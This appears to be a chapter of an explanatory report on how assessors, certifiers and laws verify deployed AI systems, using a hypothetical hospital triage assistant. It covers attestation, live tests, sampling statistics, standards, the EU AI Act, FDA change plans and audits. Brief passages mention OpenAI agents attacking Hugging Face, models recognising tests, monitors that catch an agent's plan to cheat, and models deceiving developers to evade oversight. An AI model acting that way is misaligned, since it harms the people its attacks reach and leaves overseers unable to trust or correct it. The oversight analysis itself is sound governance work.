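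## Can the behaviour of a running system be verified directly?

An assessor can test a live AI system at any time, but a compliance plan may include few such tests. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) matched the Act's duties to practical checks. They separated controls, such as procedures and documents, from tests of how a system behaves. They also classified each check by what it examines: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the "final product", meaning the deployed system and its effects on users. Five of their seven checks for robustness and safety are tests, but only one of the five examines the final product: red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

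An assessor can check deployed behaviour more directly by confirming that the running system matches the assessed configuration, repeating tests on the live service, reviewing a sample of real conversations, or collecting reports of harm.

### Confirming that it is the same system

The hospital can compare hashes only if it has the model file. When the triage assistant runs on the maker's servers, the hospital needs hardware attestation, in which a security chip vouches for what a server has loaded. It typically works as follows:

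1. As the server starts, the chip records hashes of the software and files that the server loads.
2. The hospital sends the server a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the number with a secret key that only the chip holds.
4. The hospital checks the signature against the chipmaker's public records and compares the hashes with those in the report.

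A match is strong evidence that this server loaded the listed files. The hospital still has to trust the chipmaker, and a match on one server provides no evidence about the others. Anything the chip didn't measure can differ, such as instructions that another program adds to each conversation.

Attestation also can't distinguish a bad change from a good one. When Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug, their software's hashes would have changed, but the company had approved that change and would have approved the new hashes too. Model equality testing, which compares replies statistically, needs no help from the maker, but it covers only the prompts the tester samples.

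These checks can only extend the laboratory's findings to the running system. If the laboratory never tested the assistant in Polish, a perfect match doesn't show how it treats Polish speakers.

### Repeating tests on the live service

Testers can send scripted conversations through the same website that patients use. This tests the model, instructions, filters, tools and serving software together. The testers know the right answer to each script and don't need to see any patient's data.

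Scripted tests can still miss small faults. Suppose a fault sends 0.8 per cent of conversations to the wrong servers, as happened at Anthropic, and the assistant mishandles one in ten of the emergencies that arrive there. The chance of seeing no failure in a daily run of 1,000 scripted emergencies is about 45 per cent (0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰), and over three daily runs it is about 9 per cent. These figures apply only if the assistant otherwise handles every script correctly. If it normally fails ten scripts per run, testers are unlikely to notice one more failure.

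A fault can also begin and end between two test runs. Grok's faulty instructions were live for 16 hours, so a daily test could have missed them. Another problem is that tests can have real effects. If the assistant can book appointments, scripted patients will fill the hospital's diary with false bookings. The maker could disconnect the booking tool during tests, but then the testers would not be testing the system that patients use.

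### Reading a sample of real conversations

To find out how the assistant treats real patients, someone has to read what it told them. Suppose that ten of its 200,000 daily conversations contain a dangerous reply. Clinicians read a random 1 per cent of all conversations and recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous replies they see. The expected number of detections per day is

> 10 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.08

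The first detection therefore takes 12.5 days on average (1/0.08), by which time the assistant has given about 125 dangerous replies. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection, the clinicians need about 37 days, during which the assistant gives about 373 dangerous replies (0.992³⁷³ ≈ 0.05).

The average number of dangerous replies up to the first detection depends only on the sampling rate and the clinicians' skill:

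> 1 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 125

If the assistant gave one dangerous reply a day instead of ten, the first detection would take 125 days, and about 125 patients would still have received dangerous advice. The table shows how reading more conversations, or choosing them better, changes the result, assuming a clinician needs two minutes per conversation.

| Conversations that clinicians read | Number a day | Clinician hours a day | Average time to first detection | Dangerous replies by then |
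|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1 per cent | 2,000 | 67 | 12.5 days | 125 |
| Random 5 per cent | 10,000 | 333 | 2.5 days | 25 |
| Random 10 per cent | 20,000 | 667 | 30 hours | 12.5 |
| All those flagged by an automated reviewer | about 2,000 | 67 | 3.75 hours | 1.6 |

In the last row, a language model screens all 200,000 conversations. It flags 80 per cent of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The clinicians receive about 2,008 conversations a day, of which eight are dangerous, and recognise 6.4 of those on average. They review about as many conversations as with the random 1 per cent, but get their first detection 80 times sooner.

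The automated reviewer misses the other two dangerous replies each day. If it misses them for a consistent reason, such as misreading a dialect, clinicians who read only flagged conversations will never discover the problem. If they spent 200 of their 2,000 daily readings on a random sample of unflagged conversations, they would take about 20 months on average to find the first such failure, compared with about two months under plain 1 per cent sampling. Risk-based selection finds expected failures quickly but is slow to find unexpected ones, so the random share shouldn't be too small.

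Even if the assistant gives 70 dangerous replies every week, clinicians who review a random 1 per cent sample of its replies would find no dangerous ones in about 57 per cent of weeks (0.992⁷⁰).

### What reviewers can't see

Reviewers see the assistant's advice but usually not what happened to the patient. "Stay at home and rest" may look sensible even when the patient is having a heart attack. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this missing information among the main obstacles to monitoring. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops in spring 2025 and 87 papers. It cites research showing that the correct answers needed to check a live system often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never become available.

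Privacy can prevent people from reviewing conversations at all. The NIST report notes that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also block sharing. Removing names doesn't always solve the problem, because times and other details can still identify a person. A hospital could remove more detail, but a clinician who doesn't know the patient's age is less able to judge the advice.

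The report also records doubts about both human and automated reviewers. Human reviewers may not keep up with a fast-growing service, and workshop participants had not settled how to combine them with automated judges. Because the report collects the views of practitioners and researchers rather than results from trials of monitoring methods, it shows where people struggle without establishing which method works best.

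### Collecting reports of harm

Incident reports can reveal harm that no tester thought to look for. They can also be quicker than sampling. If patients or staff report 2 per cent of the dangerous replies, the first reply they report will occur after about five days on average, compared with 12.5 days for the 1 per cent sample. The report itself may come later, because harm can take time to appear, and it comes only after the harm has happened.

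Reports are a poor measure of how often failures occur. A patient who goes to a different hospital may never tell the first one, and a news story about the assistant could double the number of reports without any change in its behaviour. Rao and colleagues at NIST found that incident databases use different criteria, that companies have little incentive to report, and that people don't know where to report each kind of problem. Users may also find reporting too much trouble.

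Some harm is spread too thinly for anyone to report. If the assistant sends slightly too many people to the emergency department, everyone there waits longer, but no patient can trace the delay to a particular reply.

### ETSI's continuous audit

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a way to turn such evidence into a regularly updated conformity status. According to its scope, it specifies a method for auditing AI systems against relevant standards and regulations, including how to issue or revoke that status. It is therefore a procedure standard, and the limits on a system's behaviour have to come from elsewhere.

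The provider first compiles the requirements that apply to its system. Where they conflict, legal duties override harmonised standards, which override industry practice and internal policy. The provider then makes them measurable in stages. For the triage assistant, the stages might look like this:

1. The quality dimension is accuracy.
2. The risk is that the assistant leaves a patient with a heart attack at home.
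3. The requirement is that it tells anyone with chest pain and shortness of breath to call an ambulance.
4. The metric is the share of such conversations in which it omits this advice, with a limit of 1 in 10,000.
5. The measurement is a weekly review of the logs by clinicians and software.

The provider must justify the limit based on the system's intended use and context, describe the uncertainty of each measurement, and allow for errors by any AI that does the measuring. But if the provider accepts a risk instead of reducing it, that risk is "not part of the assessment". A provider that accepted the risk of bad advice in Urdu could therefore remain conformant no matter how bad the advice was.

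Evidence from a live system includes logs, user inputs, system outputs, performance figures and incident reports. It also includes change records, the loaded model weights and the configuration files, which an auditor could use to check whether the running system still matches the configuration that was assessed. If another company supplies the underlying model, the provider's software can also query that company's conformity status. ETSI calls the result a "chain of assurance", in which each company vouches for its own part.

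An assessment runs whenever the provider deploys a new model, when something goes wrong, such as a drop in performance, and otherwise as often as the provider has specified for each requirement. There is no minimum frequency, and frequent checks may each cover too few conversations to support a strict limit. If 500 patients a day report chest pain with shortness of breath, a week without an omission covers 3,500 conversations. By the rule of three, that shows only that the omission rate is below about 1 in 1,200. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 conversations without an omission, or 60 days, and the maker may have replaced the model by then.

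In a self-assessment, the provider reviews its own results and records its own status. In the other types of assessment, an independent auditor or a certification body decides the status, and the specification envisages a "living certificate" that the certifier's software can renew or revoke using current data. In every type, the provider defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and runs the measurements. An outside auditor verifies or formally accepts the scope and metrics "where applicable". The auditor's independence therefore adds little unless the auditor also collects some evidence itself, for example by posing as a patient.

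Software compares each result with its limit. If the system misses a limit, its conformity status has to be revoked or adjusted, but the specification doesn't require the provider to switch the system off. In one of the specification's examples, a sales-forecasting model exceeds its limit for changes in the incoming data. The report marks the model "non-conformant (temporary)" and gives the company eight days to carry out its plan, which includes retraining. That delay may be fine for managing a shop's stock, but the triage assistant would give 80 more dangerous replies in the same eight days.

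Another example shows how a limit can weaken the requirement it is meant to measure. A customer-support assistant must put no readable personal data in its answers or logs. However, the metric allows leaks in up to 0.5 per cent of outputs and log entries, because detection tools raise false alarms and the engineers considered the remaining risk acceptable. The assistant leaks data in 0.3 per cent of cases and passes. At that rate, the triage assistant would leak data in 600 conversations a day and still conform. The company has at least published a number that others can challenge, rather than just promising to "protect personal data".

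Before ETSI published TS 104 008, a participant at NIST's workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Under the specification, "continuous" means at intervals the provider has chosen, and also whenever there is a new model.

### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

Tests and samples always leave some cases unexamined, but a mathematical proof can cover every case, including ones nobody has thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it fails to, in both cases "with respect to the world model".

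They argue that tests alone can't provide this much confidence. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its public release.

The main objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the world model. For the triage assistant, the model would have to describe how illnesses develop, how people write when they are frightened and whether they follow advice. If it wrongly assumed that patients mention their worst symptom first, the proof could be valid and the assistant still unsafe. Someone would have to check the assumption against real patients, which brings back the problems of sampling.

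Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want the world model to cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, to be cautious by allowing for more than will actually happen. But this caution can rule out useful advice. If the world model allows that any patient might be having a heart attack, the only provably safe advice is to call an ambulance every time. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that "harm" is difficult to define formally.

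A narrower property is much easier to prove. The maker could add an ordinary program that inserts the ambulance advice whenever the assistant records both chest pain and shortness of breath. Engineers could prove that this program always does so, but not that the language model will record "a tight band round my ribs" as chest pain.

Progress since 2024 has mostly come from proving narrow, formally defined properties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", but adds that current methods can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proofs for properties that can be defined formally, such as which files an AI agent may read. *Containment Verification* (2026) gives a proof about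 which actions an agent's software permits, but the proof applies to a mathematical description of the software, not to the running program. Nobody appears to have proved that a commercial language model gives safe medical advice.

Proofs about ordinary software are becoming easier to produce. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, explains why they used to be rare. The core of seL4, a verified operating system, has 8,700 lines of code and needed about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature later took around a person-year of proof work, which would be impractical for a service that changes every week. AI models can now write many such proofs, and a conventional program checks each one, so nobody has to trust the AI.

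Donaldson and his colleagues plan to use this approach to build verified software for serving language models. Such software could rule out faults like the one that made Anthropic's servers discard the most probable next word, if the specification covers them. The model's advice could still be wrong, because the verification would only show that the servers run the model faithfully.

### The scope of a live result

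The results of direct checks also need scope statements. Suppose the hospital's clinicians read a random 1 per cent of February's 5.6 million conversations and recognise two dangerous replies. If they recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous replies they read, the best estimate is 250 that month, or about nine a day. With only two detections, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one to 32 a day.

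That result describes February, and an update on 1 March could make it obsolete. It covers only the people who used the assistant that month, so it is weak evidence about the Urdu speakers who may arrive after an advertising campaign. It also covers only advice that clinicians could recognise as dangerous from the text, which leaves out data leaks and patients whose illness nobody could have guessed from the conversation. To make a claim about March, the hospital manager needs the February result, a record of what has changed since, and a reason to think the new patients resemble the old ones.

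## How do certification schemes and laws connect procedures to running systems?

A hospital could itself collect February's results, the record of later changes and the evidence about new patients, but few buyers have the staff or the access. Certification schemes and product laws divide this work among makers, certifiers and authorities. Their designers first had to solve a similar problem for toys, boilers and lifts, where nobody can test every item thoroughly and a test of a few has to support a conclusion about the rest.

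### From one sample to repeated checks

ISO/IEC 17067 is the international guidance on building a product certification scheme. A draft of the standard describes seven common types of scheme, which differ in what the certifier checks after issuing the certificate (ISO/IEC, 2012). The right-hand column applies them to the triage assistant.

| Type | Later checks | Equivalent for the triage assistant |
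|---|---|---|
| 1a | None; the certificate describes a product type | A report on one assessed configuration |
| 1b | None; a sample represents a whole batch | A finding about all of February's conversations, from a random sample |
| 2 | Samples from the market | Test conversations through the live service |
| 3 | Samples from the factory and an assessment of production | Tests of new versions before release, and a check on how the maker builds them |
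| 4 | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and an assessment of production | Tests before release, on the live service or both, with the same check on the maker |
| 5 | Samples as in type 4, with an assessment of production, a management system audit or both | The same tests, possibly with an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 6 | Periodic audits of the management system and periodic assessment of the service or process | An audit of the maker and regular assessment of the running assistant |

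Under type 1a, a maker can describe later items as manufactured in accordance with the certified type, but can't call them certified. The laboratory's report on the triage assistant supports a claim of this kind, but only while the maker keeps making the same product.

For AI, it matters a great deal whether a certifier takes samples from the factory or the market. ISO/IEC note that factory samples do not show how the distribution channel affects conformity. For a hosted model, that channel is the serving software, the hosting company and the instructions that the deployer adds. A type 2 scheme, which samples from the market, could have found Anthropic's three serving faults and the altered Llama endpoints. A type 3 scheme, which samples from the factory, would have missed them because the weights themselves were fine.

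The draft also warns that market samples are expensive, and that by the time they reveal a fault, customers already have the product. The second problem is smaller for hosted AI because the provider can replace the model for all users at once, which a boiler manufacturer can't do with its boilers. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, though it couldn't withdraw replies that users had already read.

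Types 5 and 6 are the closest to what the hospital needs, because they combine an audit of the maker with an examination of what it supplies. Type 6 is mainly for services and processes. In the draft's example, a public transport inspector checks both how the company manages cleaning and whether the vehicles are clean. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit alone doesn't examine what the maker supplies.

None of the scheme types sets how often checks take place, so the scheme's owner decides, based on the product and the probability and consequences of a failure. If the triage assistant changes weekly and the certifier samples it once a year, the certifier sees one version in 52. ISO/IEC (2013) is the final edition of the guidance, and ISO/IEC (2025) is a draft revision with annexes on other kinds of scheme, including those for management systems, inspection and testing.

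### What is a "type" when the product changes weekly?

European product law similarly lets legislators choose from a set of standard procedures, called modules, when they write a law on a particular product. The modules are set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). The National Standards Authority of Ireland explains that some modules have variants so that riskier products can get extra checks without a much heavier procedure. Under Module A, the lightest, the manufacturer itself ensures that its products conform.

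Module B is type examination. According to nlfnorm.cz's *Module B*, a notified body examines the product's technical design and confirms that it meets the law. The body can examine a complete sample that represents the intended production, or review documents and test important parts.

A type certificate isn't enough to sell the product, so legislators combine Module B with another module that connects the type to production. Under Module C, the manufacturer itself checks that its products match the type. Under C2, an outside body also tests products at random intervals. Under D, a notified body audits the production quality system, and under F, it tests either every item or a statistical sample.

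All of this assumes that production means making copies. A hosted assistant is not produced that way, and its "type" could refer to at least three things.

If the type is the file of weights, each server holds a copy, and hashes can confirm that every copy matches the original. This check takes little effort but shows little, because the instructions, filters and serving software can all change while the weights stay the same.

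If the type is instead the whole assessed configuration, each update is a new design that the previous approval doesn't cover. A maker that updates its system weekly would need up to 52 examinations a year. Module B requires a manufacturer to tell the notified body about changes that may affect conformity and get additional approval for them, which works for a boiler whose design changes every few years.

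The type could also be a specification of permitted behaviour, such as a limit on missed emergencies, together with a list of parts that may change. Each update would count as a production item that has to meet the specification. This is the most practical of the three meanings, but it makes the production check much harder because an assessor has to test the assistant's behaviour again for each version, whereas a factory inspector can measure a valve against the approved drawing.

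### Two routes through the AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't assess the type separately from production. Its two main routes to conformity for high-risk systems resemble other modules from the EU's 2008 list of conformity assessment procedures.

The internal control procedure in Annex VI is close to Module A. The provider carries it out without an outside body. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring after release are consistent with that documentation.

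Annex VII adds a notified body, which assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to carry out adequate tests itself. The only later checks that Annex VII requires are periodic audits of the provider, though the notified body may also run further tests on the system. This arrangement resembles Module H1, which combines full quality assurance with an examination of the design, and the one under which TÜV Rheinland supervised PIP.

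Most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act need only internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. Biometric systems are the exception, though their providers can also choose internal control if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Internal control might not be enough for the hypothetical maker, even though Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Software that advises patients on symptoms would probably also be a medical device, and the Act requires AI in medical devices to go through the procedure in the EU's device law, which usually involves a notified body.

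Because of the Digital Omnibus, these duties take practical effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 72 comes closest to requiring observation of the running system. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout their lifetime, to evaluate whether the systems still comply. The data may come from deployers, such as the hospital. The article sets no sampling rate or limit on errors, so a provider could satisfy it with a serious programme of clinical review, or try to satisfy it with a dashboard of user ratings, roughly the kind of evidence that misled OpenAI about GPT-4o. Authorities can investigate, but the provider ordinarily collects the evidence, and it has the most to lose from bad results.

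### When do small changes become substantial?

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

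It is unclear whether that exemption covers a provider that trains each new version offline and then swaps it in, since no single version learns while in use. The general definition may still help such a provider, because it excludes planned changes. This gives providers a strong reason to list many possible changes at the start. Under internal control, nobody outside the company reviews whether the list is too broad.

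Gradual decline is a further difficulty. Suppose the assistant initially misses 1 per cent of emergencies, and each weekly update multiplies the miss rate by 1.03. No update looks substantial. After a year the rate is

> 1 per cent × 1.03⁵² ≈ 4.7 per cent

Testing each update against the previous one would almost never detect the trend. For an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 1.03 per cent from 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the maker would need about 1.7 million emergency conversations with each version. But comparing the latest version with the one originally assessed would reveal the problem within months, using a few thousand conversations. The maker should therefore keep the original results as a fixed reference. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so anyone can compare later results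 with a published figure.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed a more detailed answer for medical devices. Congress authorised it in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

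- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update, including the criteria that a new version must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

For the triage assistant, the plan might allow monthly retraining on new ways patients describe known symptoms. Each new version would have to miss no more than 12 of 1,000 fresh emergency conversations, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its true miss rate is below 2 per cent. A version that failed would not be deployed. The maker would need new authorisation to add advice about children's medicines, because the plan doesn't include that change.

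The plan gives "type" a usable meaning for a product that changes, because the FDA approves a range of versions and a test for whether a version falls within it. Unlike under the AI Act's internal control, an outside expert can reject a lenient criterion before the first update. But the FDA doesn't test every update. It relies on the manufacturer to follow the protocol, and on inspections and reports of harm to find out if it doesn't. So although the procedure now includes a behaviour requirement, it still matters whether the manufacturer really followed it (premise 1).

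Language models fit this approach less well than narrower software does. The maker of a program that finds tumours in scans can specify a change, such as retraining on images from a new scanner, and test the retrained program on such images. If the triage assistant's maker replaces the underlying language model, almost any behaviour could change. The maker can retest the behaviours listed in the protocol, but the plan gives no assurance about the others.

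### An assurance case for one claim

Scheme rules and change plans specify which checks to do. An assurance case explains why the results of those checks justify a conclusion. It has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The safety case behind UL 4600 is one kind of assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases.

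A narrow claim about the triage assistant might be that, in April, it will omit the advice to call an ambulance in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations in which an adult writing in English reports chest pain with shortness of breath. The maker can support this claim with four smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed configuration met the limit | 30,000 varied test conversations with no omissions | The graders overlooked omissions, or the model recognised the test |
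| Patients in April get that configuration | Attestation from every server and a log of the complete instructions | Some conversations take a route that nobody logs |
| April's patients write like those in the test | A comparison with a random sample of March's conversations | An advertising campaign brings in different patients |
| The maker will withdraw the assistant if it starts to fail | A rehearsed withdrawal and reviewers with a measured detection rate | Nobody answers alerts at weekends |

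The procedural record that two clinicians graded each reply independently gives the reader a reason to trust the count of omissions, but it doesn't show that the assistant is safe. The count supports a claim about the assessed configuration, and the attestation and the comparison of patients extend that claim to April. If one of these steps is missing, the reader can see which part of the argument is unsupported.

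The last column is the most important because people who write safety cases normally start with the conclusion. A maker that has already set a release date will look for evidence that the assistant is safe, and will probably find some. In 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. They had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open, and the safety case missed the most important dangers.

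Fixed tests are harder to manipulate in this way, because a car either meets the emissions limit or doesn't. An assurance case can cover hazards that those tests miss, but only if someone has the time, access and incentive to look for reasons its claim might be false.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, two months after it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published its own guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

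The proposal directly addresses the problem of arguing toward a predetermined conclusion. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, after the training team completes the case, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI has to activate a plan to pause every affected run.

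The dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI, so the arrangement protects better against carelessness than against commercial pressure. The guidelines also provide for auditors with enough access to verify the case. The auditors' value will depend on whether OpenAI lets them publish an unfavourable opinion.

The guidelines call for checks on actual behaviour as well as paperwork. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that these checks include live monitoring that can automatically pause a run, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and limits on how far a model may recognise tests before training has to stop. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment. The hospital therefore can't substitute a case that "this training run will not cause a serious incident" for a case that "the released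 model gives safe medical advice".

By November, OpenAI was describing a wider process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI also monitors frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal ones that use tools. A customer would therefore have to ask whether its own channel is monitored. The monitors rely heavily on a model's written reasoning and actions, so they are better at detecting an agent's plan to cheat than an assistant's honest mistake about a symptom.

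### What would the auditors of frontier models examine?

Several American laws and proposals involve outside auditors for the most capable models. "Audit" can mean checking whether a developer followed its own procedures, testing its model, or observing the running system, and a law's title rarely makes clear which of these the law requires.

Illinois mainly requires a check on procedures. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it the first American law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers' safety practices. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the audit requirement applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 each of them must publish a framework describing how it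 sets risk thresholds, reduces risks and decides when a changed model needs a new review. Auditors then check what National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes as "safety-framework compliance".

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is partly right, since an auditor can expose a developer that breaks its promises. But the developer writes those promises, so one with a modest framework can pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework. The audit covers model testing indirectly, because the framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and the measures against them. An auditor can check whether those evaluations took place without repeating them.

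OpenAI has already published a document of this kind, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under a similar California law and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI lists ISO 42001 among the standards that informed its approach. An audit against such a framework could therefore examine how well a company follows procedures that it based partly on a procedure standard.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected to the audits for a different reason. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes TechNet's representative as saying that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. This objection is much stronger if auditors have to judge whether a written framework is good enough than if they only compare conduct with it. Buyers would find a judgment of the framework's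 quality most useful.

The law's scope also excludes most everyday harm. The engrossed version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model's conduct, of certain dangerous kinds, will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a triage assistant missed 200 heart attacks in 200 separate conversations, the harm wouldn't meet that definition. The law does require developers to report some behaviour outside tests, normally within 72 hours, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade oversight in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

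California's approach is voluntary but, at least on paper, examines the product more directly. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, it creates a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. These organisations must have appropriate expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess.

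California State Assembly's *SB 813*, a committee analysis from before the final amendments, defines a covered audit as either an audit of whether a system or model complies with state law or an assessment of a system or model in accordance with an advanced safety standard. Both kinds of audit examine the system or model, whereas in Illinois the audit examines the developer's compliance. The definition doesn't guarantee that the verifier will test the model, because an advanced safety standard could consist of requirements on training records, and the verifier would then review those records. The working groups that will help to identify standards under SB 813 may therefore affect what verifiers check more than the definition does.

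AB 1405, a separate California bill from the same legislative session, would require auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report misconduct by auditors. It wouldn't itself specify whether auditors read documents, test models or sample live conversations.

### Embedded evaluators and levels of assurance

An auditor who visits once a year arrives after most decisions have been made. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Wallstreetcn reported on 23 September that OpenAI would let third parties evaluate safety while it trains and develops models.

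Embedded evaluators could do all three kinds of audit. They could watch whether staff follow the release procedure, test a model before the company has polished it, and inspect live traffic after release. But working inside the company doesn't guarantee the access these audits require. Evaluators who can't see user conversations can't observe deployed behaviour, and those who have access during training may not have it afterwards. Long stays can also weaken independence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each one stays at the same plant.

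In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that differ in access and depth, from time-limited audits of particular systems at level 1 to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the developer at level 4. Auditors would verify the developer's safety and security claims and use non-public information to evaluate both its systems and its practices.

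A graded scale would help readers distinguish a week of interviews from a year of unrestricted access, when both are described as "audited". But the level would measure how thoroughly the auditors looked, and readers could easily mistake it for a safety score. The Common Criteria have the same weakness. Infineon's faulty key generator was in a product certified at level 5+. A developer could truthfully advertise a level 3 audit that had found serious problems, or one that had examined only its defences against theft of the weights. Certificates would be much harder to misread if they printed the level next to the claims examined, the version and dates covered, and the auditors' conclusion on each claim.
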